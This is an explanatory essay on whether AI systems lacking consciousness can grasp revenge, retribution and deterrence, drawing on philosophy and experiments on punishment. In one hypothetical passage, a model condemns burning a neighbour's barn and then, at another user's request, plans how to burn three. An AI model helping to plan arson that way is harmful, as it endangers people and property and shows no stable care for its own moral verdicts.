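# Whether AI Without Consciousness Can Understand Revenge, Retribution and Deterrence

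## What revenge, retribution and deterrence mean, and what it takes to grasp them

Revenge, retribution and deterrence are different reasons for harming a person who has done harm. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about them for centuries, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now raise the question of whether a machine that feels nothing can understand them. One case shows how much the three ideas differ. A farmer loses his barn to a fire that his neighbour set. A month later, at night, the farmer burns down the neighbour's barn.

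Suppose a man burns his neighbour's barn because the neighbour burned his, and he wants the neighbour to suffer a loss for it. This is revenge, which is harm that a person does to someone, and wants to do, because of an injury to himself or those close to him. If he instead thinks that a man who burns a barn deserves to lose one, would be content for anyone else to burn it, and would stop at one barn, he is after retribution. Retribution is punishment justified by what the wrongdoer deserves and limited by the gravity of the wrong. If he bears no grudge and has no view about justice, but owns a second barn and wants the neighbour to see what he would lose by setting another fire, his aim is deterrence. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain.

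Someone who watched only the fire could not tell these apart, because they differ in the farmer's reason for lighting it. A real farmer would probably have several of these reasons at once.

### Revenge and retribution

According to Stainton's *Revenge* (2006), an act of revenge has four elements: an agent, a target, a harm the agent believes the target did to him, and a harm he intends in return. Stainton argues that feelings such as anger or the relish of getting even don't make an act revenge. He describes a player who follows "tit for tat" in a repeated game, cooperating while his opponent cooperates and answering each betrayal with one of his own. The player follows this rule because it gives him the best long-run result, but he is also hot-blooded and enjoys watching cheats suffer. Stainton says he still isn't taking revenge, because anger is not why he retaliates. By the same reasoning,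 a farmer who fumes while he pours the paraffin, but lights it only to protect his second barn, is deterring his neighbour. If a farmer who wants revenge pays a labourer to light the fire, only the farmer is taking revenge, because the labourer is doing it for the wage.

Retribution depends on desert, meaning what a person is due, good or bad, because of what he did. A claim about desert has a subject (the neighbour), an object (the loss of a barn, or something equally bad) and a basis (the arson). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Retributive Justice* (2014), Alec Walen bases the retributive view on three principles. The first is that people who do certain kinds of wrong deserve to suffer a proportionate punishment. The second is that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment. The third is that nobody may intentionally punish the innocent,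 or punish the guilty out of proportion to what they did. Many philosophers also hold that desert does not depend on institutions, so the neighbour could deserve punishment even in a valley with no court.

It is also disputed whether the farmer may be the one to punish him. Lester Hunt, in *Punishment and Revenge*, observes that English speakers use "punish" only for people with authority over the person they harm. A parent who slaps a child punishes the child, but a man who slaps a friend for an insult is only getting back at him. On that usage, the farmer's fire is punishment only if he is a magistrate. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that where there is no government, everyone has a right to punish offenders in proportion to their offence. So the farmer can be described as exacting retribution only if Locke is right or the farmer is a magistrate.

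The best-known account of how revenge and retribution differ is in the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* (Levy, 2014) quotes his five contrasts in full. They are easiest to follow when applied to the barns.

- **The injury.** Retribution answers a wrong. Revenge may answer a mere injury or slight. If the neighbour was burning stubble with all due care and a freak wind carried the sparks, the farmer can still want revenge, but there is no wrong to punish.
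- **The limit.** The seriousness of the wrong caps retribution. Nothing in the idea of revenge stops the farmer from burning the house as well.
- **The personal tie.** An avenger acts because of what someone did to *him*, or to his father or his group. A stranger with no connection to the farm could exact retribution.
- **The pleasure.** Nozick thought that revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering. Retribution need involve no emotion, or else it involves a different one, pleasure at justice being done.
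- **The generality.** Someone who punishes because the wrongdoer deserves it commits himself to general principles that call for punishment in similar cases. The avenger has no such commitment. He may avenge this fire and let the next one go.

The contrast about pleasure is the weakest. In *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, Rosebury (2009) imagines a parent who kills her child's murderer because she cannot bear that he goes on living. She takes no pleasure in the killing and is indifferent to what he feels, yet it still seems to be revenge. Rosebury defines revenge as a deliberate injury that someone inflicts out of resentment at an earlier one, which requires an emotion but not pleasure.

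Philosophers also disagree about the other boundaries. As Rosebury points out, Charles Barton insists that revenge requires a judgement of moral wrong, while Suzanne Uniacke defines it as payback for an injury, whether or not the injury was a moral wrong, and uses "vengeance" for the moral kind. So a person or machine that hesitates over whether the accident with the stubble can give rise to "revenge" may still understand the word.

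Levy objects more broadly that a desire for revenge is what drives people to support criminal punishment, and that Nozick's contrasts do not refute this. When the state prosecutes, it acts in the victim's place, and a crime also injures the society whose law the criminal broke. Levy argues that the state therefore has something personal to avenge, even on Nozick's terms. Nozick himself did not try to separate revenge and retribution completely. Walker (1995), in *Nozick's Revenge*, remarks that most retributivists work hard to distance themselves from vengeance, whereas Nozick gave weight to the analogy between the two. Levy may well be right about people's motives, but revenge and retribution would still differ in structure. A judge who privately longs for vengeance still has to stop at the deserved sentence and give the same one to the next arsonist, while the farmer doesn't have to do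 either.

### Deterrence

Deterrence has a condition that one can write down. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave it as the first of his rules for legislators in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789): the value of the punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence. Otherwise people will commit the offence anyway and the punishment will be so much suffering thrown away. Because offenders sometimes escape, what counts is the expected cost. If *p* is the probability of punishment, *c* is what the punishment would cost the offender and *g* is what he gains from the act, the threat deters him when

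*p* × *c* > *g*.

Suppose the neighbour would gain £3,000 by burning the farmer's barn, because hay prices would rise, and his own barn is worth £10,000. If he thinks there is an even chance that the farmer will find out and burn his barn in return, his expected loss is £5,000 and he doesn't do it. If he thinks the chance is one in ten, his expected loss is £1,000 and he goes ahead. To deter him at those odds, the farmer would have to threaten a loss of more than £30,000, three times the value of the neighbour's barn. Bentham accepted this consequence, writing that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is and the longer it takes to arrive. For habitual offenders, he thought the punishment might also have to outweigh the profit of earlier undetected offences.

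A retributivist has to object here. The neighbour burned one barn, and the odds of catching him don't affect how wrong that was. If three barns is more than he deserves, the farmer may not burn three, even if nothing less will work as a deterrent.

The formula simplifies by treating the neighbour as indifferent to risk, when a cautious man would give up sooner, and by measuring everything in money. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) uses a more general version, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. On this account, criminals can have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits. Bentham had already answered the objection that angry people do not calculate, replying that "all men calculate" and that passion does too, more or less.

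Deterrence depends on a threat's credibility, which is the degree to which its target believes the threatener will carry it out. A farmer who fully intends to retaliate but whom everybody takes for a coward deters no one. The farmer's fire can't protect the barn he has already lost, only affect later decisions. Levy uses the standard terms "specific deterrence" for discouraging the offender from doing it again and "general deterrence" for discouraging other people, who learn from his example.

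The differences between the three ideas are clearest when some detail of the case changes. If the neighbour and everyone else believe that lightning struck his barn, the fire deters nobody. Whether it is still revenge is disputed. Nozick held that an avenger wants his target to know why he is suffering. Stainton thinks this is too strong, although he grants that the best cases of revenge are those where the target does understand why. Stainton thinks retribution, unlike revenge, must send the wrongdoer a message about how wrong his act was.

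The neighbour might instead be deep in debt and delighted to collect the insurance on the barn. Stainton describes almost the same case, with a house instead of a barn, and says that the avenger *seeks* revenge but fails to *get* it, because he has done the other person no harm. The neighbour has not been punished either, since punishment has to impose some hardship. But if the rest of the valley doesn't know about his debts, the sight of the ashes may still deter other people from arson.

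In a third variation, somebody else set the first fire. The farmer's act then fails as revenge, because the neighbour did not wrong him, and it is unjust as retribution. It may work well as general deterrence, though, if everyone believes the neighbour was guilty. Critics of purely deterrent theories of punishment have long made this point. Walen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the reverse case. A judge can send a convicted rapist, now too ill to reoffend, to live at leisure on a tropical island, on condition that he regularly poses for films in prison clothes. The public sees the films, so the threat of punishment still deters. Many people feel that there is some reason to treat him more harshly, and since deterrence is already achieved, that reason must be about desert.

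### What "autonomous consciousness" runs together

People who doubt that AI can understand revenge, retribution or deterrence sometimes give its lack of "autonomous consciousness" as the reason. The phrase combines several properties, and a creature could have some without the others.

Consciousness here means subjective experience. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A person smelling smoke has an experience, while a smoke alarm presumably detects smoke without having one. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. The farmer's dread as he runs towards the flames is unpleasant, but his glimpse of the gatepost on the way probably has almost no valence. Revenge seems closely tied to valence. A being that saw colours and heard sounds, but never experienced anything as pleasant or unpleasant, would be conscious but would never have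 felt what makes people want to get even.

A will of one's own is different again. It means having aims that nobody else assigned and being able to revise them. A cow has experiences but not much will in this sense. A large company arguably comes closer, since its policies outlast all of its directors, though hardly anyone thinks the company feels anything. AI agents that work for hours without further instructions act independently, but that is weaker than having a will, because someone else usually assigned the task.

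Someone who says that AI cannot understand revenge because it isn't conscious might mean that it has never felt anger, that nothing is good or bad for it, or that it has no desires of its own. Each of these objections needs a separate answer.

The question also assumes that today's AI systems have no experience, which philosophers and scientists dispute. Some think that experience depends on how a system processes information, in which case a computer could in principle have it. Others think it requires a living body. There is no agreed test for it. Readers who suspect that today's systems have experiences can treat the question as hypothetical and ask how much a system without any could still understand about revenge, retribution and deterrence.

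A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing cut into words and pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The writing includes statutes, sentencing remarks, revenge tragedies and a good deal of moral philosophy. After this stage the network can continue almost any text, and would continue a speech defending blood feud as fluently as one against it. The developers then train it to behave as an assistant. They show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own, which people or other models grade, and they adjust the numbers to make the better-graded kind more likely. Both stages shape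 the answer when a chatbot calls the farmer's fire wrong, but neither includes an injury to the model comparable to having a barn burned down.

### Having the concept, evaluating and caring

Whether a system can grasp or evaluate revenge is more than one question. Having a concept means being able to recognise its instances, draw the right inferences from it and tell it from similar concepts. A system with the concept of revenge could sort out the cases of the lightning, the insurance and the wrong man, including the points on which philosophers disagree. If it learned that the neighbour had died in his sleep before the farmer could act, it would infer that the farmer has lost his chance of revenge on him, but that burning the barn might still warn the rest of the valley.

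Having the concept of revenge is less demanding than taking revenge. Stainton argues that nothing can take revenge unless it can form intentions, act for reasons and suffer harm, and already has the concept of revenge. He compares seeking revenge to bidding three no trump in bridge, which you can't do without knowing what it is. But his argument doesn't show that something unable to take revenge, for example because it cannot be harmed, must also lack the concept.

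Evaluating means reaching a justified verdict about whether an act of revenge, a punishment or a threat is right. Whether the farmer was right to burn the barn depends on whether the neighbour deserved to lose it, whether it was the farmer's place to take it from him, whether there were animals inside, and how likely a feud was to follow. A verdict reached without considering any of this might be correct by luck, but it would not be justified.

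Caring means being moved by moral considerations for their own sake. Someone who cares about justice puts down the matches when he realises he has the wrong man, even if nobody would ever find out.

People can have one of these without another. A scholar of blood feuds may know how to work out whose turn it is to kill, but have no considered view about whether anyone should. A bored judge may hand down sound sentences for thirty years because the job pays well. The farmer's six-year-old daughter may be heartbroken for everyone involved and want things put right without knowing whether her father has done justice or committed a crime.

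A machine could show the same gaps. One model might label every version of the barn case correctly but approve or condemn the fire depending on how the user phrased the question. It would have the concept but not evaluate reliably. Another might give good reasons why one barn is the most the neighbour could deserve to lose, and a minute later, at a different user's request, plan just as carefully how to burn three. That model can evaluate, but it is hard to see any sign that it cares.

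Having the concepts, evaluating and caring are not completely separate. Evaluation depends on the concepts, because nobody can justify the verdict that the farmer took more than the neighbour deserved without having the concept of desert. It is much less obvious that evaluation depends on caring, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. The doubts about consciousness also differ in what they call into question. The doubt that arises because a machine has never been angry most directly concerns whether it has the concept of revenge. The doubt that arises because nothing is good or bad for it also concerns its verdicts, while its lack of a will of its own matters mainly for whether it could care.

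## Why people punish: anger, desert and deterrence

People who doubt that a machine can understand revenge usually have anger in mind. They think someone who has never been furious can't know what the farmer wanted when he picked up the paraffin. The strength of this doubt depends on what anger does in people who punish, and on whether it makes them want to give wrongdoers what they deserve, to deter future wrongs or to do something else.

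Anger's most obvious effect is to make people pay to harm others even when they gain nothing from it. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player accepts, both get their shares. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often refuse offers below about 30% of the total. Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan proposed in 1996 that people refuse low offers because the offers make them angry. This explanation is still prominent, though there are others.

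Revenge can also be pleasant, though the satisfaction doesn't necessarily last, and people tend to want it soon. *Venganza y placer*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, describes an analysis of 53 research projects with more than 14,000 participants, in which people got satisfaction from small acts of retaliation, many of them only imagined. It also describes a 2021 experiment in which 58% of people preferred to take revenge at once rather than later.

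None of this shows what an angry person wants. The farmer might want his neighbour to get what he deserves or might want the fires to stop, and he may not know which.

### What sentences depend on

People asked why they punish tend to agree with every respectable reason they are offered. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) avoided this problem by giving people short accounts of crimes and changing the details. They varied details that matter for giving the criminal what he deserves, such as how much harm he did and why he did it, and details that matter only for deterrence, such as how hard the crime is to detect and how much publicity the sentence will get.

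In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. Some read about a man who embezzled from his employer, others about one who dumped toxic waste to increase his profits. In another version, the crime was always embezzlement, but the man either passed the money to his company's underpaid workers overseas or spent it on a lavish life and gambling debts. The worse crime or motive raised the average rating from 4.1 to 5.4, or from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. Details relevant to deterrence moved the average by only about a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

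They should have mattered a great deal by Bentham's reasoning that a penalty should be harsher when the offender is less likely to be caught.

The students had noticed the information. In a second experiment, with 329 students, those who read about a crime that was hard to detect rated it as much harder to detect than the others did (5.6 against 2.8), but ignored this when they chose a sentence. When Carlsmith and colleagues asked a separate group of 117 students to sort facts about crimes by the theory of punishment they belonged to, 68% matched the detection rate to deterrence, so most students could see what the concept of deterrence required even though they didn't apply it.

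Ninety-six of the students in the second experiment passed sentence twice more after reading descriptions of the two theories. Their average hardly changed when they sentenced as believers in desert (3.7, compared with 3.8 at first), but it rose to 4.8 when they sentenced as believers in deterrence. It rose whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so they seem to have taken deterrence to mean harsher punishment in general.

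In a third experiment, 351 students endorsed both philosophies when asked directly, rating desert at 5.4 out of 7 and deterrence at 4.7. They also thought a company should put more effort into preventing future embezzlement (5.5) than into catching the current embezzler (4.2). But they didn't recommend more prevention when embezzlement was hard to detect. They did recommend more when the embezzler was gambling the money away than when he was giving it to poor workers, a difference that makes him more blameworthy without obviously making future embezzlement more likely.

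These experiments addressed anger by asking the students how morally outraged they were. In the first experiment, outrage and the perceived seriousness of the crime together accounted statistically for the whole effect of the desert details on the sentence. In the second, outrage accounted for part of it. This fits the idea that people feel how bad a crime is and punish to match, but it doesn't prove it, because a student who rates his outrage at 6 may be reporting a feeling or only a judgement that the act was outrageous, which he could make calmly.

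Some evidence suggests that anger has its own effect on how people punish. Carlsmith and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock (1998), in which anger that the researchers provoked in one setting predicted how harshly people punished in an unrelated one, though accountability also played a part. Anger carried over from one case to another may be a bad guide to what anyone deserves, but that is a separate dispute.

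### Punishment its target never learns of

The Princeton students punished invented criminals at no cost to themselves. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) made people pay to punish, and kept some of the punishments secret from their targets. A secret punishment can't deter its target, just as the farmer's fire can't deter a neighbour who thinks lightning struck his barn. If people still pay for secret punishments, they must want something other than deterrence.

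Their game has three players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. It goes as follows.

1. The punisher and the bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to the trustee. The experimenters multiply whatever they entrust by a number between 2 and 6.
2. The trustee decides whether to send back nothing, a quarter or a half of the resulting sum to one of them. A computer decides what the other gets.
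3. The punisher receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it on reducing the trustee's earnings. Each franc he spends takes two from the trustee.

Suppose the multiplier is 4. The punisher's 5 francs become 20, and the trustee could send back 10 but sends nothing. The punisher can then spend 2 francs to take 4 away from the trustee, without receiving any of that money himself.

In some games the trustee's decision affected the punisher, and in others it affected only the bystander, making the punisher an uninvolved third party. In "open" games the trustee later learned from a message whether the punisher had punished him. In "hidden" games he got no message and couldn't work it out from his earnings, because he didn't know how much he had received in total or how much the computer had sent back.

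The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment. Each man then played 54 games, with different partners in every game. The researchers had collected the partners' real decisions in advance. At the end, the researchers picked one game at random and paid the players according to its outcome.

The men punished trustees who sent back nothing more often than those who sent back a quarter or a half, even when the punishment was hidden. Crockett and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The effect of the amount returned on whether the men punished the trustee was 1.08 in open games and 0.61 in hidden ones when he had short-changed the punisher, and 0.89 and 0.56 when he had short-changed the bystander. The evidence is weakest for how much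 the men would spend on secretly punishing someone who had cheated another person, where the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Envy or a dislike of inequality probably explains some of the punishment, but it can't explain all of it. Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer chose both repayments, so that the trustee had the same money but hadn't decided to keep it. The men still punished some of these trustees, but when the repayment was zero, they spent less on hidden punishment than when the trustee had made the choice.

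Crockett and colleagues call the remaining motive retributive, a label that covers both revenge and retribution as philosophers separate them. A man who secretly fines someone for cheating him could be seeking either, but if he secretly fines a stranger for cheating another stranger, desert is the better explanation because he has no injury of his own to avenge. The men showed the motive in both situations, but more strongly when the loss was their own. We would expect this pattern if people generally want cheats punished and a personal grievance adds to that desire.

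The men hardly admitted to any of this. When they rated their own motives afterwards on a five-point scale, retributive motives averaged 1.75 and deterrent ones 3.06. Those who said they cared about deterrence did spend more on open than on hidden punishment, with a correlation of 0.42. For retribution, the correlation between what the men said and what they did was only 0.02. Some of them may have been embarrassed, and others may not have known their motives. This poses a problem for the view that having had the urge to punish gives a person insight into it, because these men presumably had the urge, yet what they said about it didn't help predict when they would act on it.

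All the punishers were young men in Zurich playing for a few francs. Their willingness to punish in secret shows that the motive exists, but it is a poor basis for estimating the motive's strength in a courtroom or a feud.

### Punishment as a message

Outside the laboratory, people who are punished nearly always find out, and they usually learn that someone objects to what they did. Perhaps punishers mainly want to express that objection, and a hidden fine was only the closest option in Crockett and colleagues' experiment. The men did punish more when the trustee would find out, and they may have hoped to teach him a lesson. But as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge, it also hurts to learn that somebody has punished you, so some of the extra punishment may have come from the wish to hurt.

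Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, separated three things a punisher might care about: how much money each side ends up with, whether the transgressor suffers, and whether he believes he is suffering because of what he did. In a preregistered experiment with 1,959 people, punishers wanted transgressors to understand why they were suffering. There was very little evidence that any punishers wanted the suffering alone.

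This seems to conflict with the hidden fines, but the two results can both be true. In each of Crockett and colleagues' games, the punisher could only choose whether to punish, not whether the punishment was hidden. Someone who would much rather have sent a message might still have settled for secretly taking the money. On that reading, pure retribution is a real motive, but one that people fall back on when they can't send a message.

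Other experiments suggest that a message alone can achieve much of what punishment is meant to achieve. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020) found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates clearly but takes nothing from the offender to be as effective as one that takes something from him. In three studies, Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014) found in *Get the Message* that victims' satisfaction with a punishment depends on how the offender responds. In what appears to be the same research, summarised in The Conversation's *Victims want offenders to change*, participants could punish someone who had behaved selfishly. They became satisfied only if he changed his attitude. If he was indifferent, or if they heard nothing back from him, they were no more satisfied than before they had the power to punish.

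Nozick's claim that an avenger wants his target to know why he is suffering may be too strong as a definition, as Stainton thought, but it is a rather good description of what most people want. The experiments also suggest that deterrence, in the narrow sense, isn't quite what people hope for. A neighbour who leaves the farmer's second barn alone because he is afraid of losing his own has been deterred, but if Funk and colleagues are right, the farmer would still feel that something was missing until the neighbour was sorry.

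### How anger could work as a deterrent

So the sentences people choose ignore the facts that matter for deterrence, and people will pay for punishments that cannot deter. But Michael McCullough, Robert Kurzban and Benjamin Tabak argue in *Cognitive Systems for Revenge and Forgiveness* (2013) that the function of revenge is to deter, even if the avenger isn't thinking about deterrence.

McCullough and colleagues propose that natural selection gave humans a psychological system that produces revenge, and that its function is to deter. In their account, our ancestors had to cope with others who robbed, injured and killed them and their relatives. An individual who retaliated would teach the attacker, and anyone watching, to expect to gain less from harming him again. A trait's function, in this sense, is the effect that made it spread. Hunger spread because it kept animals nourished, but a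 hungry man can want food without thinking about nutrition. In the same way, an angry man can want his enemy to suffer without thinking about the future.

Revenge takes effort and can be dangerous, and it can also wreck a useful relationship. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, which inhibits revenge when the relationship is valuable and the offender seems unlikely to repeat the offence. A farmer who needs his neighbour's help to get his hay in has more reason to forgive him than someone who barely knows him.

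The usual explanation for why anger serves this purpose better than calculation is the commitment problem, which the economist Robert Frank applied to the emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose an aggressor gains 10 by attacking. If the defender retaliates, the defender loses 3 and the aggressor loses 20. The two will meet only once, and nobody is watching.

After the attack, the defender would lose another 3 by retaliating and recover nothing, so if he only calculates, he lets it go. The aggressor can work this out beforehand, so he attacks and keeps his 10. He would lose twice that if the defender retaliated, but he doesn't expect retaliation. Swearing to retaliate doesn't help the defender either, because both of them know that he will be better off breaking his word when the moment comes.

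Now suppose that the defender has a temper, and that after an attack he retaliates with probability *q*, whatever it costs him. The aggressor's expected gain is then

10 − 20*q*,

which is positive when *q* is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. An aggressor who puts *q* at 0.6 expects to lose 2, so he doesn't attack. The hot-tempered defender keeps what he has and never actually has to spend the 3. He is better off because he is disposed to do something that would not be worth doing if it came to the point.

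This is the same condition as before, *p* × *c* > *g*, and the values *p* = 0.5, *c* = 20 and *g* = 10 are on the borderline. Because of the commitment problem, a defender can't simply choose a high *p*. A clever aggressor knows that *p* is zero if the defender calculates whether retaliating is worthwhile.

A hot temper deters attacks only if aggressors can see it. Suppose a victim loses 10 when attacked and another 3 if he retaliates. A hot-tempered man who always retaliates loses 13 each time an aggressor misjudges him, while a calculating man loses 10 in every encounter. The hot-tempered man therefore does better if aggressors misjudge him in less than about 77% of encounters (10/13). Frank thought that real anger helps here because it shows in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake.

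A calculating defender has more reason to retaliate when people meet repeatedly. Losing 3 by retaliating today is worthwhile if it has more than a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 10 tomorrow. But this reasoning fails if both sides know which encounter will be the last. The defender won't retaliate in that encounter, because there are no later losses to prevent. Retaliating in the encounter before it therefore can't deter an attack in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier encounter, back to the first. Someone who retaliates out of anger isn't affected, because his decision doesn't depend on how many encounters are left.

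The arithmetic leaves out the aggressor's own temper. If he answers retaliation with another attack, the defender's 3 could become much more, and two men who are both known for never letting anything go can ruin each other. The calculation shows how a disposition to take revenge could benefit someone, but not that it benefited our ancestors often enough to explain why people have it.

The evidence on how people punish is mixed for McCullough and colleagues. Hidden punishment seems to be a problem for them because it deters nobody, but they could reply that secret punishment was rare in small groups, so there was little selection for anger that switches off when no one will find out. Crockett and colleagues point to a mechanism other than deterrence. In most evolutionary models, punishment works by making cheats less successful, so that there are fewer of them in later generations, whether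 or not the cheats know that anyone has punished them.

A newer study fits a pure deterrence account less well. Petrova (2026), in *Why humans punish*, reports research in two very different societies in which people wanted offenders to repay what they had taken and then pay an extra penalty. A deterrence theorist would predict the extra penalty, but it is harder to see why a system that existed only to deter would match the repayment to the victim's loss.

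The calculation about commitment doesn't depend on feelings. The aggressor stays away because *q* is above 0.5. He would do the same if the defender had no temper but had paid a labourer in advance to burn down the aggressor's barn after any attack, and had then left the country and couldn't be reached to cancel the order. An automatic device that no one could disconnect would work as well. Anger supplies the commitment in people, but a system without feelings could in principle make credible threats by other means. Whether it would *understand* them is a separate question, because a device that retaliates automatically can deter an attack without having the concept of deterrence.

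### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Arguments about AI and revenge are usually about whether a machine can understand revenge. Some experiments have instead made the machine the target, which lets researchers examine whether revenge needs a target that can suffer.

*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants, in which people gave up their own money to punish an algorithm that had treated them unfairly. They did so about as often as they punished an unfair human, and they were about as angry. The research appears to be that of Eng and Yam (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*. They found that people were less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human, although only some of this held up when they repeated the comparison. According to Dolan,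 people had a stronger sense of justice if the machine's reply sounded hurt or promised fairer offers.

This is close to what Funk and colleagues found with human offenders, but it doesn't establish what was missing. Sounding hurt is a sign of suffering, and promising fairer offers is a sign that the machine has understood why it was punished. Either seems to help. The participants may also have been reacting to the words without believing that the machine suffered or understood anything.

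If the algorithm can't be harmed, someone who pays to fine it has, in Stainton's terms, sought revenge without getting it, like the farmer who burns a barn its owner is glad to lose. If people partly realize this, we would expect them to feel less satisfied, as they do.

People do not always treat machines like human wrongdoers. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports another set of experiments, in which people were less outraged when an AI refused loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving after an explanation of how the algorithm had picked up its bias from historical data. These people were judging as observers, whereas those in the other experiments were responding to unfair treatment of themselves. This may partly explain the different results, since Crockett and colleagues found that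 retributive motives are stronger in victims than in third parties, but nobody seems to have tested this with machines as the wrongdoers.

Willingness to punish a robot also depends on the setting. Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021) found some willingness among people who watched the robot in online videos, but laboratory participants were unwilling to blame or punish it.

People can also want to punish a machine without believing that the punishment would achieve retribution or deterrence. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, found this when they asked 3,559 people about automated agents that cause harm. Respondents wanted to punish the agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them.

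The real target in all these cases may be human. Someone who fines an algorithm may be angry with the company that runs it, whose owners can mind losing money. That would explain the urge to punish without supposing that anyone wants revenge on software, but it would less easily explain why a reply from the machine itself makes people feel better.

Animals are a useful comparison because they can suffer but can't understand a reproach. *Judging the Goring Ox* (2014) asked people about animals that had attacked someone. General deterrence is impossible in such cases, because other animals won't learn of the punishment. The greater the loss people saw in the attack, the more they thought the animal deserved to die. They also thought killing the attacker was more deserved than killing an almost identical animal of the same species.

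People will try to punish a target that can't feel, and will say that a target deserves death even when it can't understand why. Neither suffering nor understanding seems necessary for the urge to punish. Both may affect whether punishing feels like justice, but the experiments on machines are not yet good enough to show which matters more.

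## Whether having the concepts requires having felt anger or pain

Someone who thinks a machine can't understand punishment because it has never suffered could argue like this:

1. To punish someone is to make him suffer.
2. Nobody can know what suffering is without having suffered.
3. A language model has never suffered.
4. Therefore a language model does not know what punishment is.

A similar argument about revenge is based on resentment instead of suffering. The argument is that avengers act on resentment and only people who have felt resentment know what it is, so a model that has never felt it doesn't know what revenge is.

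The whole discussion assumes that models have never suffered. The claim that punishment makes people suffer is slightly too strong, since the men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment could fine a cheat who never noticed the fine. But a fine is a punishment only because people generally mind losing money, so the concept of punishment does seem to include the idea of things going badly for someone. The remaining claim is that one must have suffered to know what suffering is.

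"Knowing what suffering is" can mean being able to tell who is suffering, what caused it and what they would give up to make it stop. It can also mean knowing how suffering feels, which almost everyone would agree requires some experience of it. But the conclusion follows only if having the concept of punishment requires knowing how suffering feels. The four steps don't support that claim, so it needs a separate argument.

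### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source of this requirement is concept empiricism, the view that people get all their concepts from experience, either directly or by combining simpler concepts. Hume applied it to revenge in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748): "A man of mild manners can form no idea of inveterate revenge or cruelty." He thought ideas were faint copies of feelings and sensations, so a person who had never felt vengeful would have no feeling to copy.

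Hume himself may be a counterexample. In the short autobiography he wrote in 1776, he described himself as mild and not much inclined to enmity, yet his *History of England* is full of reprisals, which he explains without obvious trouble. He also allowed an exception to his rule, saying that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. A mild man who has been irritated could perhaps form the idea of revenge in the same way, but a machine without feelings would have no such experience to start from.

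The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson devised a more careful case in 1982. His character Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns everything there is to know about the physical world from black-and-white books and television (PhilPapers, *Knowledge argument*), then leaves and sees colours. According to Alter (2017), in *Knowledge argument*, Jackson's point was that she now learns what it is like to see in colour, so the physical truths she already knew were not all the truths there are. Jackson has since given up the argument. Some critics deny that Mary learns anything. Others accept that she does but deny that this refutes physicalism, the view that everything is physical. David Lewis, for example, defended the reply that she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but learns no new fact.

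One can imagine a version of Jackson's Mary who has read everything about feuds but has never been angry. When someone burns down her barn and she feels anger for the first time, she presumably learns something. But the story depends on how much she already knew. Jackson's original Mary, who has never seen red, can say which things are red and why traffic lights use the color, and nobody says she has no idea what "red" means. Derek Ball thinks she can have even the concept of what red looks like before she sees it. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019) point out in *Notes to Qualia* that he doesn't think she needs to get this concept from other speakers.

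John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is about understanding in general. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, he follows the rules to answer them, and they take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that the man understands neither the questions nor the answers, and that a computer running a program does no more than he does. If the questions were about the farmer and his neighbour, the man could correctly answer who wanted revenge without knowing that a barn had burned down. The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, which might understand as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know any Chinese.

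If Searle is right, language models lack the concept of a barn as well as the concept of revenge. His argument doesn't depend on the fact that revenge involves feeling, so it doesn't support the view that a machine could understand deterrence but not revenge.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, makes a newer argument in a 2026 essay that Mint carried. He objects to the constitution that Anthropic, a rival developer, wrote for its Claude models, because he thinks it trains them to act as if they had experiences. He argues that simulating something is different from instantiating it, just as a computer model of a hurricane can't damage a house. An opioid changes a person's pain by binding to receptors in the body, but he says a language model has no comparable biology or pharmacology and can describe pain perfectly without feeling any. Suleyman writes that animals feel first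 and describe later, whereas a language model only produces the description.

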